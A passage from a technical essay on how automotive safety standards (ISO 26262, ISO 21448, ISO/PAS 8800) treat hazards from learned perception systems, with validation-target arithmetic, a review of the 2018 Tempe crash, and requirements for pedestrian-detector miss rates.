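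Engineers first decide which hazardous behaviours to analyse further. According to Betschinske and colleagues, they may drop a behaviour if each of its hazards is either controllable in general (C0) or harmless (S0). This decision does not depend on exposure, so a hazard rated QM under ISO 26262 can still need attention. For example, Abbaspour and colleagues rate the unintended activation of a hands-off driving function QM, but they also rate it S2 and C2 and conclude that ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk.

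If engineers assume an attentive driver and rate SMIRK's failure to detect a pedestrian as C0, the event also drops out of the ISO 21448 analysis. That rating is harder to defend here, though, because ISO expects engineers to consider foreseeable indirect misuse, such as a driver relying on the emergency brake instead of watching the road.

For a behaviour that remains, engineers look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. If the risk is too high, they can improve the system, restrict where it operates, hand control to the driver or take measures against misuse. They then test known hazardous scenarios directly. For unknown ones, ISO recommends exploring real traffic and running long-term tests with a fleet of cars.

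### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

An acceptance criterion states how much risk is acceptable. A validation target is a test result that would show that the system meets the criterion, such as a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. ISO does not prescribe a level of risk, but it lists several principles from which engineers can derive one:

- **ALARP:** reduce the risk until further reduction is no longer reasonably practicable.
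- **MEM** (minimal endogenous mortality): compare the risk with people's natural risk of death.
- **Positive risk balance:** prevent more harm than the system causes.
- **GAMAB** (from the French for "globally at least as good"): be at least as safe as comparable existing systems.

Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct ISO's own example, which concerns ghost braking. The criterion is that the emergency-braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers take the yearly distance driven by all vehicles, M, and the yearly number of rear-end collisions, A, and calculate the average distance between collisions:

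B = M ÷ A

In a country with 600 billion kilometres of driving and 200,000 rear-end collisions a year, B would be 3 million kilometres. Engineers can multiply this by a safety factor and correct for collisions in which the human driver ahead had good reason to brake.

The comparison allows as many false stops as there are collisions. This is strict in one respect, because most unnecessary braking does not end in a collision. Betschinske and colleagues point out that it is also lenient, because false stops are allowed on the grounds that the system prevents collisions, and it cannot prevent all of them.

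To get from the criterion to a validation target, ISO's example assumes that events follow a Poisson distribution. This means that they occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate r. The probability of seeing no event in t hours is then e^(−rt). Testers usually want 95% confidence, so they choose a test long enough that a system with the rate r would pass by luck only 5% of the time:

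e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

The same factor applies to distance. Testers need to drive about 9 million kilometres without a single case of ghost braking to show that it occurs less than once in 3 million kilometres. If one case occurs, the factor rises from 3 to about 4.7.

| Rate to rule out | Hours needed with no event | Hours needed with one event |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4,700 |
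| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 47 million |

A fleet of 100 test cars driving 16 hours every day would need 51 years to complete 30 million hours. A system whose true event rate was one-tenth of the limit would still have a 26% chance of failing the test by having at least one event.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful for a detector that performs poorly on dark clothing, because its errors will be more frequent on winter evenings. The test drives therefore need the same mix of conditions as everyday driving.

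Engineers can reduce the effort by testing dangerous situations separately. Czarnecki and Kuwajima multiply the rate at which a situation occurs by the probability that the system fails in it. Suppose a driverless car meets a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk once in 1,000 hours, and engineers accept one failure to brake from this cause in 10 million hours. They can then accept one failure in 10,000 such encounters, and testers can show that the car meets this limit with 30,000 encounters and no failures. On public roads, those encounters would still take 30 million hours. On a test track or in a simulator, testers can stage them one after another, but only if they already know that dark coats are a problem.

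Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the published ways of shortening road tests and found that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. The work was funded by Continental, an automotive supplier that would presumably have preferred a different result. The researchers also report that, for highly automated driving, ISO's derivation leads to test distances too long for anyone to drive. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a document on automated driving systems, suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current Level 2 systems, which is affordable but does not follow from ISO's derivation.

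### Rare hazards

Koopman and Widen acknowledge that ISO 21448 relies on repeated testing and revision to find hazards. But in their view it still assumes that engineers can make the specification complete enough before the car goes on sale. That assumption would be wrong if most of the risk came from a *heavy tail*, a very large number of different situations, each extremely rare.

Two hypothetical cars illustrate the difference. Each behaves hazardously once in 100,000 hours, and engineers fix every problem they find during 30 million hours of testing.

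| | Car with few causes | Car with a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of triggering conditions | 10 | 10,000 |
| Each one occurs once in | 1 million hours | 1 billion hours |
| Conditions found in testing | All 10 | About 300 |
| Hazardous behaviour after the fixes | Almost none | Once in 103,000 hours |

In the second car, fifty years of test-fleet driving has achieved almost nothing. The example treats every condition as separate, which may be too pessimistic for a learned component. Retraining a network on one unusual costume may help it with others, as long as it does not introduce new errors.

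Nobody has measured how heavy the tail is for real cars, but reported incidents suggest considerable variety. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that followed an articulated bus, tracked its front half, ignored its rear half and drove into it. In another case, robotaxis stopped because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile network.

ISO addresses this by continuing the process after release. Clause 13, added in the 2022 edition, requires manufacturers to monitor cars in use, which can include checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. Manufacturers then update the specification with what they find. A large fleet encounters rare conditions much sooner than a test fleet does. A million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would encounter about a third of the second car's 10,000 conditions in the first year. But they would also behave hazardously about 4,000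 times that year, with members of the public in and around them.

A strict validation target would have kept that car off the road, because such a target counts every event, whatever its cause. Under a limit of one event in 10 million hours, the car would have failed with about 300 events in 30 million hours. Monitoring can therefore supplement a demanding test before release but is a poor substitute for one, and manufacturers cannot afford to run such a test for highly automated cars.

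### The revision of the standard

ISO is preparing a second edition of ISO 21448. According to DIN, the project began on 14 October 2025. ISO's entry for the new edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, records that study of a working draft started on 3 July 2026, so the text is still at an early stage.

The draft's scope statement is the same as in 2022. It refers to hazards "caused by functional insufficiencies" and leaves out faults covered by ISO 26262. This may mean little, since committees often begin with the published text. Subcommittee 32 is revising ISO 26262 at the same time, so it could define "hazardous behaviour" and make the two definitions of a hazard consistent.

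## Is a learned model's wrong output a malfunction?

ISO 21448 excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers, so engineers who apply both standards have to decide which one covers a failure to detect a pedestrian. The answer depends on how they interpret malfunctioning behaviour, which ISO 26262 defines as "failure or unintended behaviour of an item with respect to its design intent". On a narrow reading, a malfunction requires a fault, so a pedestrian detector that performs as well as it did in validation has not malfunctioned when it misses somebody. On a broad reading, any behaviour contrary to the design intent is a malfunction. This includes every missed detection that leads to harm, because the car is not meant to hit people.

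Both readings concern the item, not the network inside it. A car can make up for a few missed images by braking harder afterwards, so it may do what its designers intended even while its detector is wrong. The dispute is about misses that last long enough to change what the car does.

### The case for requiring a fault

Since 2018, ISO 26262 has defined a failure as the result of a fault, and the surrounding definitions also deal with faults. This supports the narrow reading of "malfunction", but the existence of ISO 21448 supports it more strongly. If every harmful miss were a malfunction, ISO 26262 would already cover most of what ISO 21448 was written for, and ISO would have had little need for the term "functional insufficiency".

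Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, divide the standards in the same way. They write that ISO 26262 is not designed for the performance limits typical of AI components.

The narrow reading also gives engineers a task they can finish. They can search the training data for wrong labels, protect the memory that holds the weights and test the program around the network. When they have dealt with the faults, they have done what ISO 26262 requires.

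This leaves a gap in coverage. Under ISO 26262, a driverless car could run people over without any malfunction, as long as its detector had no faults and missed people no more often than the manufacturer had validated. The manufacturer also chooses that rate, so a detector accepted with 20% misses would be as free of malfunctions as one accepted with 7%. ISO 21448 closes the gap for the systems in its scope, but its first version appeared only in 2019, and it uses acceptance criteria instead of ASILs.

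It can also be hard to tell from a few collisions whether a model still performs as validated, because estimating an error rate takes many encounters. Suppose the manufacturer accepted one failure to brake in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the cars on the road fail three times in their first 10,000. Even if the true rate is exactly the accepted one, there is an 8% chance of three or more failures, so the engineers could not be confident that anything was wrong. Thirty failures in 100,000 encounters would show that the true rate is higher than the accepted one. On the narrow reading, then, engineers may not know whether the early collisions were malfunctions until many more have occurred.

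### The case for counting every deviation

The broad reading is closer to the wording of the definition, which includes "unintended behaviour" without requiring a fault. ISO's definition of an error also supports this reading. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that applying it to perception means comparing the output with the ground truth, which is what was actually on the road. A detector that returns no box for a visible pedestrian has therefore made an error, regardless of the error rate its manufacturer accepted.

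This works less well for the rest of the driving software. When the car makes a prediction, there is no ground truth to compare it with, because several futures are possible. Czarnecki and Kuwajima would count it as an error if the software ruled out a likely future, such as another car turning. They would judge a planned path by how far it departs from a desired policy, so the judgment again depends on what the designers wanted.

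Some researchers place a learned model's wrong outputs under ISO 26262. Salay and colleagues treat them as failures like those of any other software. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider component insufficiencies to fall under both standards, but add that ISO 26262 does not sufficiently cover those of AI components.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American vehicle-safety regulator, does not need to find a fault either. According to Koopman and Widen, it treats a behaviour or design as a safety defect once it can link that behaviour or design to a pattern of losses. One investigation covered at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, in which 15 people were injured and one died. The recall that eventually followed was based on a pattern of crashes in which the system had operated outside its intended conditions and had not made drivers watch the road. It did not name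 a defect that engineers could reproduce.

In another case, the regulator obtained a recall of a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). This went further than even the broad reading would, because the behaviour is hard to call unintended when the designers had programmed it.

The problem with the broad reading is clearest in a driverless car, where failing to brake for a pedestrian is rated ASIL D. Every collision caused by a missed detection would violate a safety goal at the highest integrity level. The engineers would have to look for a systematic fault to remove, but a sound model has none. Suppose the car meets ten pedestrians an hour and fails to brake for one in a million. That is one failure in 100,000 hours, or 10,000 FIT, 1,000 times the ASIL D target for random hardware faults. ISO 26262 has no corresponding target for software, so the engineers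 could not argue that a lower rate was low enough.

ISO 26262 requires the absence of unreasonable risk, not of all malfunctions, so an assessor could accept some misses. Somebody would then have to set an acceptable rate of misses and show by testing that the car stays within it. The procedure for doing so is in ISO 21448, so an engineer who adopts the broad reading still needs that standard.

### Where the choice makes a difference

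Engineers draw up nearly the same list of hazards under either reading, because they do so before anyone knows the causes. The choice of reading matters later, when they derive requirements for the detector and judge its test results. Under the narrow reading, they meet the safety goal by controlling faults, while under the broad one they also have to account for what a fault-free detector misses.

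An event can also be included in the hazard analysis but excluded afterwards because of its rating. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on roads such as motorways. A perception module, partly based on neural networks, checks whether the car is on a suitable road. In the hazardous scenario, the car is on a similar road close to a motorway, and the module wrongly places it on the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then follows a wrongly computed path, leaves its lane and hits something.

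In the HARA, this is an unintended activation, which either a crashed program or a wrong classification could cause. The team justifies its QM rating by the driver's responsibility, but the rating table already gives QM for S2, E2 and C2. The rating would rise to ASIL A with exposure at E3 and ASIL B at E4. The appeal to the driver is also hard to reconcile with C2, where up to one driver in ten cannot avert the harm.

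Under ISO 21448, the S2 and C2 ratings are enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that this risk exceeds the acceptance criterion rather than measuring it. Their example therefore supports the claim that a QM function can need a SOTIF analysis, but it is not evidence that this function is too dangerous.

As an illustration, they would allow the module one false classification in ten hours of driving, and they mention a limit of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, the car would travel 1,000 kilometres in ten hours, so it would meet the limit only if no more than one false classification in 1,000 led to an undesired event. A measurement would have to establish that proportion, which would depend on where the errors occur and how drivers respond.

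A programmed component could make the same mistake. A simple rule that compares the car's satellite position with a map could identify the wrong one of two parallel roads as the car's location if the position were off by a few metres.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

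| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
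| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification of her changed, it stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was, although the sensors were tracking her across the road. The designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

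The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the system to suppress braking for one second if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a faster build-up of braking than the design allowed. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the woman within those limits. In this situation, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually instead of braking fully. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

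Estimates based on the recorded speeds indicate that the wrong predictions mattered more than the suppressed second of braking. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact. Leaving aside processing delays, it could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding its braking limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. If the car had started to brake immediately, within the same limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

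ISO 26262 is written for vehicles in series production, so applying it to a test car is only a thought experiment. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. The software did what its designers had specified when it dropped the woman's earlier positions and suppressed the brakes. A learned component probably produced the unstable classification, since the NTSB says that developing such systems relies on machine learning. On the narrow reading, the classification was a malfunction only if the component had a fault or performed worse than Uber had established in its tests. A person could therefore die in this way without any malfunction, unless an assessor called the specification itself a systematic fault.

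The broad reading does not give a simple answer either. The system malfunctioned if judged by its purpose, which was to drive without hitting anyone. But the written design left emergencies of this kind to the operator, and the car behaved accordingly, so Uber could have said that the behaviour was intended.

ISO 21448 fits the crash better. The unstable classification is a performance insufficiency, and the rules about earlier positions, crossing pedestrians and braking are insufficiencies of specification. The triggering condition is a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. This was a known scenario. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely met people crossing in such places and were trained for it.

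Either weakness alone might have been harmless. The software could have predicted the woman's path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. Keeping her earlier positions would have given it several seconds of sideways movement to use, whatever the classification. Uber changed the rules after the crash, and in its own simulation a later version of the software recognised the woman 88 metres away and braked in time. The simulation tested all the changes together, so it does not show which one was decisive.

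The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB called such distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation and criticised Uber for doing too little about it. Uber had stopped sending a second operator in each car and rarely checked the videos of the remaining operator.

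It had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off in automated mode, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### Would hand-written software do better?

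Much of what went wrong in Tempe had little to do with machine learning. The rules about an object's earlier positions would have caused the same trouble with a hand-written classifier whose results kept changing. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that researchers and standards committees separate the problems of AI too strictly from those of every automated car.

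Uncertainty about the world is distinct from uncertainty about the system. Developers cannot foresee every situation on public roads, which makes it hard to specify safe behaviour for any driving software and to define the range of inputs it has to handle. AI researchers often list defining the inputs as an AI problem, although it affects conventional software too. Other problems are specific to learned models, such as gaps in the training data, networks that nobody can interpret, and outputs that change considerably when an image changes slightly.

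Nolte and colleagues illustrate their argument with a hypothetical automated car driving along a straight city street past a row of parked vehicles. A pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step out. The hazardous behaviour is to continue in the lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake. The cause is a gap in the specification, which omits the possibility of hidden areas with people in them. At this stage, the risk is "independent of any specific system implementation".

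Suppose the pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead and the car detects them instantly. At 50 km/h, braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs almost 14 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 26 km/h. At 30 km/h, it stops in 5 metres. Even a perfect detector cannot prevent the collision at 50 km/h, so the designers have to specify that the car slows down where its view is blocked.

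If the perception and planning software is learned, the gap in the specification also becomes a gap in the training data. Nolte and colleagues would then require the data to include hidden areas, labelled as such. So machine learning adds work even in their example, where it does not create the risk.

The example supports their argument partly because recognition hardly matters in the case they chose. By contrast, a network may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, even one in plain view, because of the images it learned from. A hand-written detector would also make errors here, probably more of them, since nobody knows how to write good rules for recognising people. But an engineer could trace those errors to the rules that caused them. The learned detector differs in this case mainly because its failures are so hard to explain and repair.

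Nolte and colleagues recommend analysing the car's behaviour first, without assuming a cause. An electronic failure, a limited sensor, a poorly trained network and a gap in the specification can all lead to the same collision. Engineers can agree on the hazard and the safety goal, then use each standard's methods for the causes it covers. They don't need to decide what counts as a malfunction until they choose those methods. However, this approach requires a definition of a hazard that does not mention its cause, and ISO 26262 offers one only in a note.

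### Seven hard cases

If a disturbance in the car's memory changes one bit of a stored weight, that is a random hardware fault, so any harmful behaviour that results is a malfunction on both readings. Salay and colleagues similarly regard an artificial neuron that randomly changes its connections as a conventional fault, not one peculiar to neural networks. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit number format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, whereas flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into a number with 39 digits. The constants in an ordinary program are just as vulnerable. Error-correcting codes, which Part 6 of ISO 26262 recommends at every ASIL, can protect both.

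Suppose the people who labelled a network's training images drew no boxes around wheelchair users. Salay and colleagues count defects in a training set as faults, so a car that then fails to brake for a wheelchair user has malfunctioned even on the narrow reading. The case is harder to decide when the wrong labels are scattered through the data. To show that they caused a particular miss, engineers would have to correct them, retrain the network and see whether the miss disappears. Because training is unstable, it might disappear for an unrelated reason. A wrong entry in a program's lookup table is a similar mistake, but a programmer can trace its effect directly.

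Engineers can write requirements for training data and check the data against them. If they required night scenes and nobody collected any, the data depart from their specification, and an assessor can call that a fault. If the requirements never mentioned night, the data meet their specification. On the narrow reading, whether a wrong output at night is a malfunction then depends on whether a mistaken requirement counts as a fault. On the broad reading, it depends only on whether the function is meant to work at night. Under ISO 21448, engineers would treat the weakness as an insufficiency whether or not the requirements mentioned night, with darkness as part of the triggering condition. The same problem would arise if a programmer tuned a hand-written contrast rule on daytime pictures.

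The two readings differ most plainly when a miss falls within the accepted error rate, because the engineers knew that such misses would occur and can point to no fault. ISO 21448 allows them to accept the misses if the total risk meets the acceptance criterion. Some programmed components also have miss rates, such as a radar filter that separates weak echoes from noise, but a program that only compares the time to collision with a 4-second limit has none if the time it receives is correct.

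A person riding an electric unicycle may resemble nothing in the training images. There is no fault unless the data requirements included such riders. In ISO 21448 terms, this is an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody discovers it. A programmer who had never thought of unicycles would not have written a rule for them either, but could add a default category for unrecognised objects. Uber's software had such a category but assumed that objects in it would stay where they were, which was wrong for a person crossing the road.

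A car that learns by trial and error from rewards might break traffic laws to reach its destination sooner. Salay and colleagues trace such behaviour to a fault in the reward function. But the reward function is arguably the most exact statement of what the designers wanted, and the car satisfies it. It is therefore unclear whether the behaviour departs from the design intent, as it was with the brake motor that switched off on a slope. ISO 21448 avoids this difficulty because it covers insufficient specifications. Conventional planning software that minimises a hand-written cost function would also break the law if the programmer forgot to penalise doing so, but a learning system is more likely to find loopholes that nobody thought of because it tries so many actions.

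If the system works as designed but the driver relies on it too much and stops watching, there is neither a fault nor unintended behaviour. Both readings of ISO 26262 therefore exclude the resulting harm, as Salay and colleagues recognised when they asked for a wider definition of a hazard. ISO 21448 covers it as foreseeable indirect misuse. It makes no difference to the driver whether a person or a training program produced the software. Long experience of a car that usually drives without trouble gives a driver little reason to keep watching, and the operator in Tempe had completed the test route 73 times in automated mode.

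The table assumes that each case leads to harm. The design intent is the written specification in the narrow reading and the purpose of the function in the broad reading.

| Case | Malfunction on the narrow reading? | Malfunction on the broad reading? | Covered by ISO 21448? | Would a programmed component fail alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in a stored weight | Yes | Yes | No, left to ISO 26262 | Yes |
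| Mislabelled training images | Yes, if engineers can trace the miss to the labels | Yes | Arguably, as a performance insufficiency | Yes, with wrong stored data, but the cause is easier to find |
| No night scenes in the data | Only if the data requirements included them, or if their absence from the requirements counts as a fault | Yes, if the function is meant for night driving | Yes | Yes, if its programmer tuned it by day |
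| Miss within the accepted error rate | No | Yes | Yes, but engineers may accept the risk | Yes, if it interprets noisy signals |
| Object never seen in training | No, unless the data requirements included it | Yes | Yes, as an unknown scenario at first | Often, unless it treats unknown objects with caution |
| Reward exploited by a learned policy | Disputed | Yes | Yes, as an insufficiency of specification | Yes, with a flawed cost function, but with fewer surprises |
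| Driver stops watching | No | No | Yes, as foreseeable indirect misuse | Yes |

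## How ISO/PAS 8800 traces hazards to errors of AI systems

Hazard analysis and risk analysis are outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. According to its introduction, ISO expects engineers to do both at vehicle level, under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific standard. The document therefore adds no AI hazards to those found in that analysis. If a network misses a pedestrian, the hazard is still the car's failure to brake, which engineers have already recorded. ISO/PAS 8800 helps them work out how an AI system could contribute to that hazard and what they should therefore require of the system.

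Some descriptions of ISO/PAS 8800 contradict ISO's introduction. For example, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) says that the document's lifecycle includes identifying "hazards specific to AI behaviour". This matters in practice because an engineer who listed biased training data as a hazard would have nothing to rate for severity or controllability.

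Because hazards stay at vehicle level, the list of hazards does not change when a learned detector replaces a programmed one. This matches the order Nolte and colleagues recommend, with behaviour first and causes later. The drawback is that ISO/PAS 8800 cannot make up for a hazard that the vehicle-level analysis missed.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers follow adapted clauses of ISO 26262 for malfunctioning behaviour of an AI system and an extension of ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. A draft from August 2024 listed the adapted parts of ISO 26262 as Part 4 on system development, Part 6 on software and Part 8 on supporting processes. It did not list Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, but the published text refers to the whole series. Engineers still have to decide whether a missed pedestrian is a malfunction, but the answer matters less because one document now gives guidance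 on both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies.

ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to some systems that ISO 21448 does not cover. ISO's example is an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance, which falls outside ISO 21448 because it does not need to understand a traffic situation. The AI can carry out the function itself or serve as a safety mechanism for something else.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no miss rate for a pedestrian detector. ISO explains that applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptable risk, so each project has to make its own argument that its AI system is safe enough.

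Chen and colleagues describe ISO/TS 5083, which ISO was still drafting in December 2024, as a technical specification for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. It covers the vehicle as a whole, and an annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these automated vehicles. The related ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives guidance on AI in safety functions for any industry and sorts AI technologies by how well existing standards fit them.

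### AI systems, components and models

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main definitions in ISO/PAS 8800. The last column applies them to SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking function.

| Term | Meaning | Example in SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | An element that provides an AI-based function and contains one or more AI components | Pedestrian detection as a whole |
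| AI component | A model, or a step that prepares its input or processes its output | The code that discards boxes with low confidence |
| AI model | Something that draws inferences from an input, such as a trained network with its weights | The network that finds pedestrians |

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system and the models in it. ISO 26262 still applies to the item, all its other elements and any AI component that is not a model.

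The code that discards boxes therefore falls under ISO 26262, although it affects how many pedestrians the AI system misses. If an engineer raises the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the code still meets its specification and the network is unchanged, but the system misses more pedestrians. Neither a review of the code nor a test of the network alone would reveal the problem. Testing the whole AI system against its own requirement would, which is a good reason to define the AI system as a separate level.

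### From root cause to safety impact

According to ISO, its causal model explains where an AI system's functional insufficiencies come from, and engineers use it to derive safety requirements and risk-reduction measures. The clause on the model covers a cause-and-effect chain, then classes of root cause, and finally a classification of errors by their impact on safety.

Burton (2022) described a similar chain earlier in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. Burton's chain adds two links to the ISO 21448 account of the dark coat. The first comes before the network's weakness and is its root cause, here training data with few people in dark clothing. The second comes after the network's wrong output and is the software that processes that output. This software could compensate for a missing box, for example by keeping the pedestrian's last known position for a few frames.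 If the software does not compensate, and the car may therefore act unsafely, Burton calls the result a safety-related failure.

Root causes can also include the model's design, engineers' incomplete knowledge of what the car will encounter, or changes in the surroundings since they collected the data. A fault in the computer that runs the model can produce the same missing box, but Burton leaves such faults to the existing functional-safety standards.

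Safety measures can act at different points in the chain. Better data and training address the root cause and the weakness, while monitoring and plausibility checks in the car address the wrong output. The chain also shows why engineers need to classify errors by their effect. A bounding box that is three pixels too wide does not change what the car does. Failing to detect a pedestrian matters if the pedestrian is in the car's path, but not if they are walking away on the far pavement.

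Following the chain backwards from a particular miss is harder, and Burton acknowledges that unexplainable models limit this kind of analysis.

### From a safety goal to a miss rate

A safety goal such as "brake for pedestrians in the car's path" says nothing about images or boxes. According to Burton, engineers have to define who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden the system must detect them, and how many wrong outputs in a row the car can tolerate. They can then write the requirement as a contract:

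for every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds

A is the set of assumptions about the situation, such as a pedestrian within 50 metres who is at least half visible. M(i) is the output of the AI system for that input, and G is what the output must guarantee, such as a box around the pedestrian. No learned detector fulfils this for every input, so Burton replaces it with a probability:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ the accepted minimum

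To estimate this probability, engineers need test images that occur in the same proportions as on the road, but nobody knows those proportions exactly. A single probability per image also doesn't show how the errors are spread over time, which can matter far more than the average.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 14 metres, so the car has 6 metres, or 0.45 seconds, before it must start to brake. At ten frames a second, ignoring processing delays, the detector can miss the pedestrian in at most four successive frames.

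The detector misses 1% of pedestrians per frame. In an hour of frames that show a pedestrian, it produces 36,000 × 0.01 = 360 misses. Most are harmless, because the next frame corrects them. The chance of five in a row depends on how the 1% comes about:

| Source of the misses | Chance of missing a pedestrian five times in a row |
|---|---|
| Each frame has an independent 1% chance of a miss | 1 in 10 billion |
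| The network never detects one pedestrian in 1,000, because of their coat, and misses the others in 0.9% of frames | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The network never detects one pedestrian in 100 and always detects the others | 1 in 100 |

All three detectors have the same miss rate and the same 360 misses per hour, but the third leads to a failure to brake 100 million times as often as the first.

To derive a miss rate from the safety goal, engineers have to work in the other direction. They might accept one failure to brake in 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian who steps out this close, the same limit as in the earlier example of the dark coat. If misses are independent, the permitted miss rate per frame is the fifth root of 1/10,000, or about 16%, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame out of seven would pass. If the same coat causes a miss in every frame, the engineers instead have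 to ensure that this happens with no more than one pedestrian in 10,000. The second detector in the table exceeds that limit tenfold, although its miss rate is only 1%.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) gives an example of how strongly misses can cluster. In one driving-simulator scenario, the car turned a corner into a low sun, and its pedestrian detector missed a pedestrian in 12 successive frames while glare saturated the camera. If misses were independent and occurred in 1% of frames, the chance of 12 in a row would be 1 in 10²⁴.

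For this reason, Burton suggests setting a maximum number of successive errors and requiring similar error rates across classes of input. The exact wording of a requirement also affects which errors it allows. Yang and Wang required the detector to report each pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. If a pedestrian is in range for 50 frames, the detector can miss the pedestrian in five consecutive frames and still comply.

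Abbaspour and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 stresses a traceable link, in both directions, between each safety requirement on the AI and the requirements on its datasets. As in the earlier example, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure to verify a limit of one in 10,000, which is 150,000 images at five frames per encounter. But 150,000 images of 500 people would not be enough, because the network may detect a person in a particular coat in all of their images or in none. In the worst case, a test without failures would show only that the network misses fewer than one person in about 170. The dataset requirement should therefore state how many different people and conditions the images have to include.

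### Two published sets of requirements

Borg and colleagues published SMIRK's requirements in 2022, more than two years before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case for a learned component. AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements and moves through requirements on the model, data, training and verification to installation in the vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 follows much the same route. AMLAS requires 34 items of evidence, even for a function designed for a very narrow range of conditions.

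SMIRK's two limits on misses are 7% on average and at most one miss in 99% of five-image sequences. If they apply to the same images, they are poorly matched. With independent misses at 7%, the detector would miss a pedestrian at least twice in about 4% of sequences, four times what the second limit allows. It would need a miss rate of about 3.3% to meet that limit.

Borg and colleagues also learned that the formula they used to choose among trained models encoded trade-offs, such as how many missed pedestrians are worth one false alarm. Unless the whole team discusses such trade-offs, a safety decision can end up inside a training script. The researchers also found that simulated images are especially weak as negative examples (images where the detector should find no pedestrian). This makes SMIRK's limit on false positives harder to verify than its limit on misses.

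Abbaspour and colleagues derived requirements under ISO/PAS 8800 itself, for the module that decides whether a car is on a road where the driver may take their hands off the wheel. They started from a requirement for diverse sensing and added others step by step:

- **From desired properties of the AI:** at least 99% correct classifications, and no more than one false classification in ten hours.
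- **From the safety analysis:** a confidence score at least five times a second, and a driver alert with controlled braking within 100 milliseconds if it falls below 0.80.
- **From known weaknesses:** a check of the camera and satellite positioning every ten minutes, and a reduction to 10 km/h if the position has drifted by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds.
- **From measures outside the car:** a map update at least every 24 hours.

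Abbaspour and colleagues offer the derivation only as an illustration of where requirements can come from. It is useful for that, but its numbers are less convincing. At five outputs a second, the module classifies the road 180,000 times in ten hours, so an accuracy of 99% would permit 1,800 wrong outputs, while the other half of the same requirement permits only one. Slowing to 10 km/h on a motorway could also cause a rear-end collision, so that measure would have to go back to the vehicle-level hazard analysis.

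None of the figures is derived from the accepted risk. Abbaspour and colleagues would compare the system's measured risk with the target afterwards and tighten the requirements if necessary, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This could eventually produce a safe system, but engineers would not know at the start what to aim for.

### The step without a method

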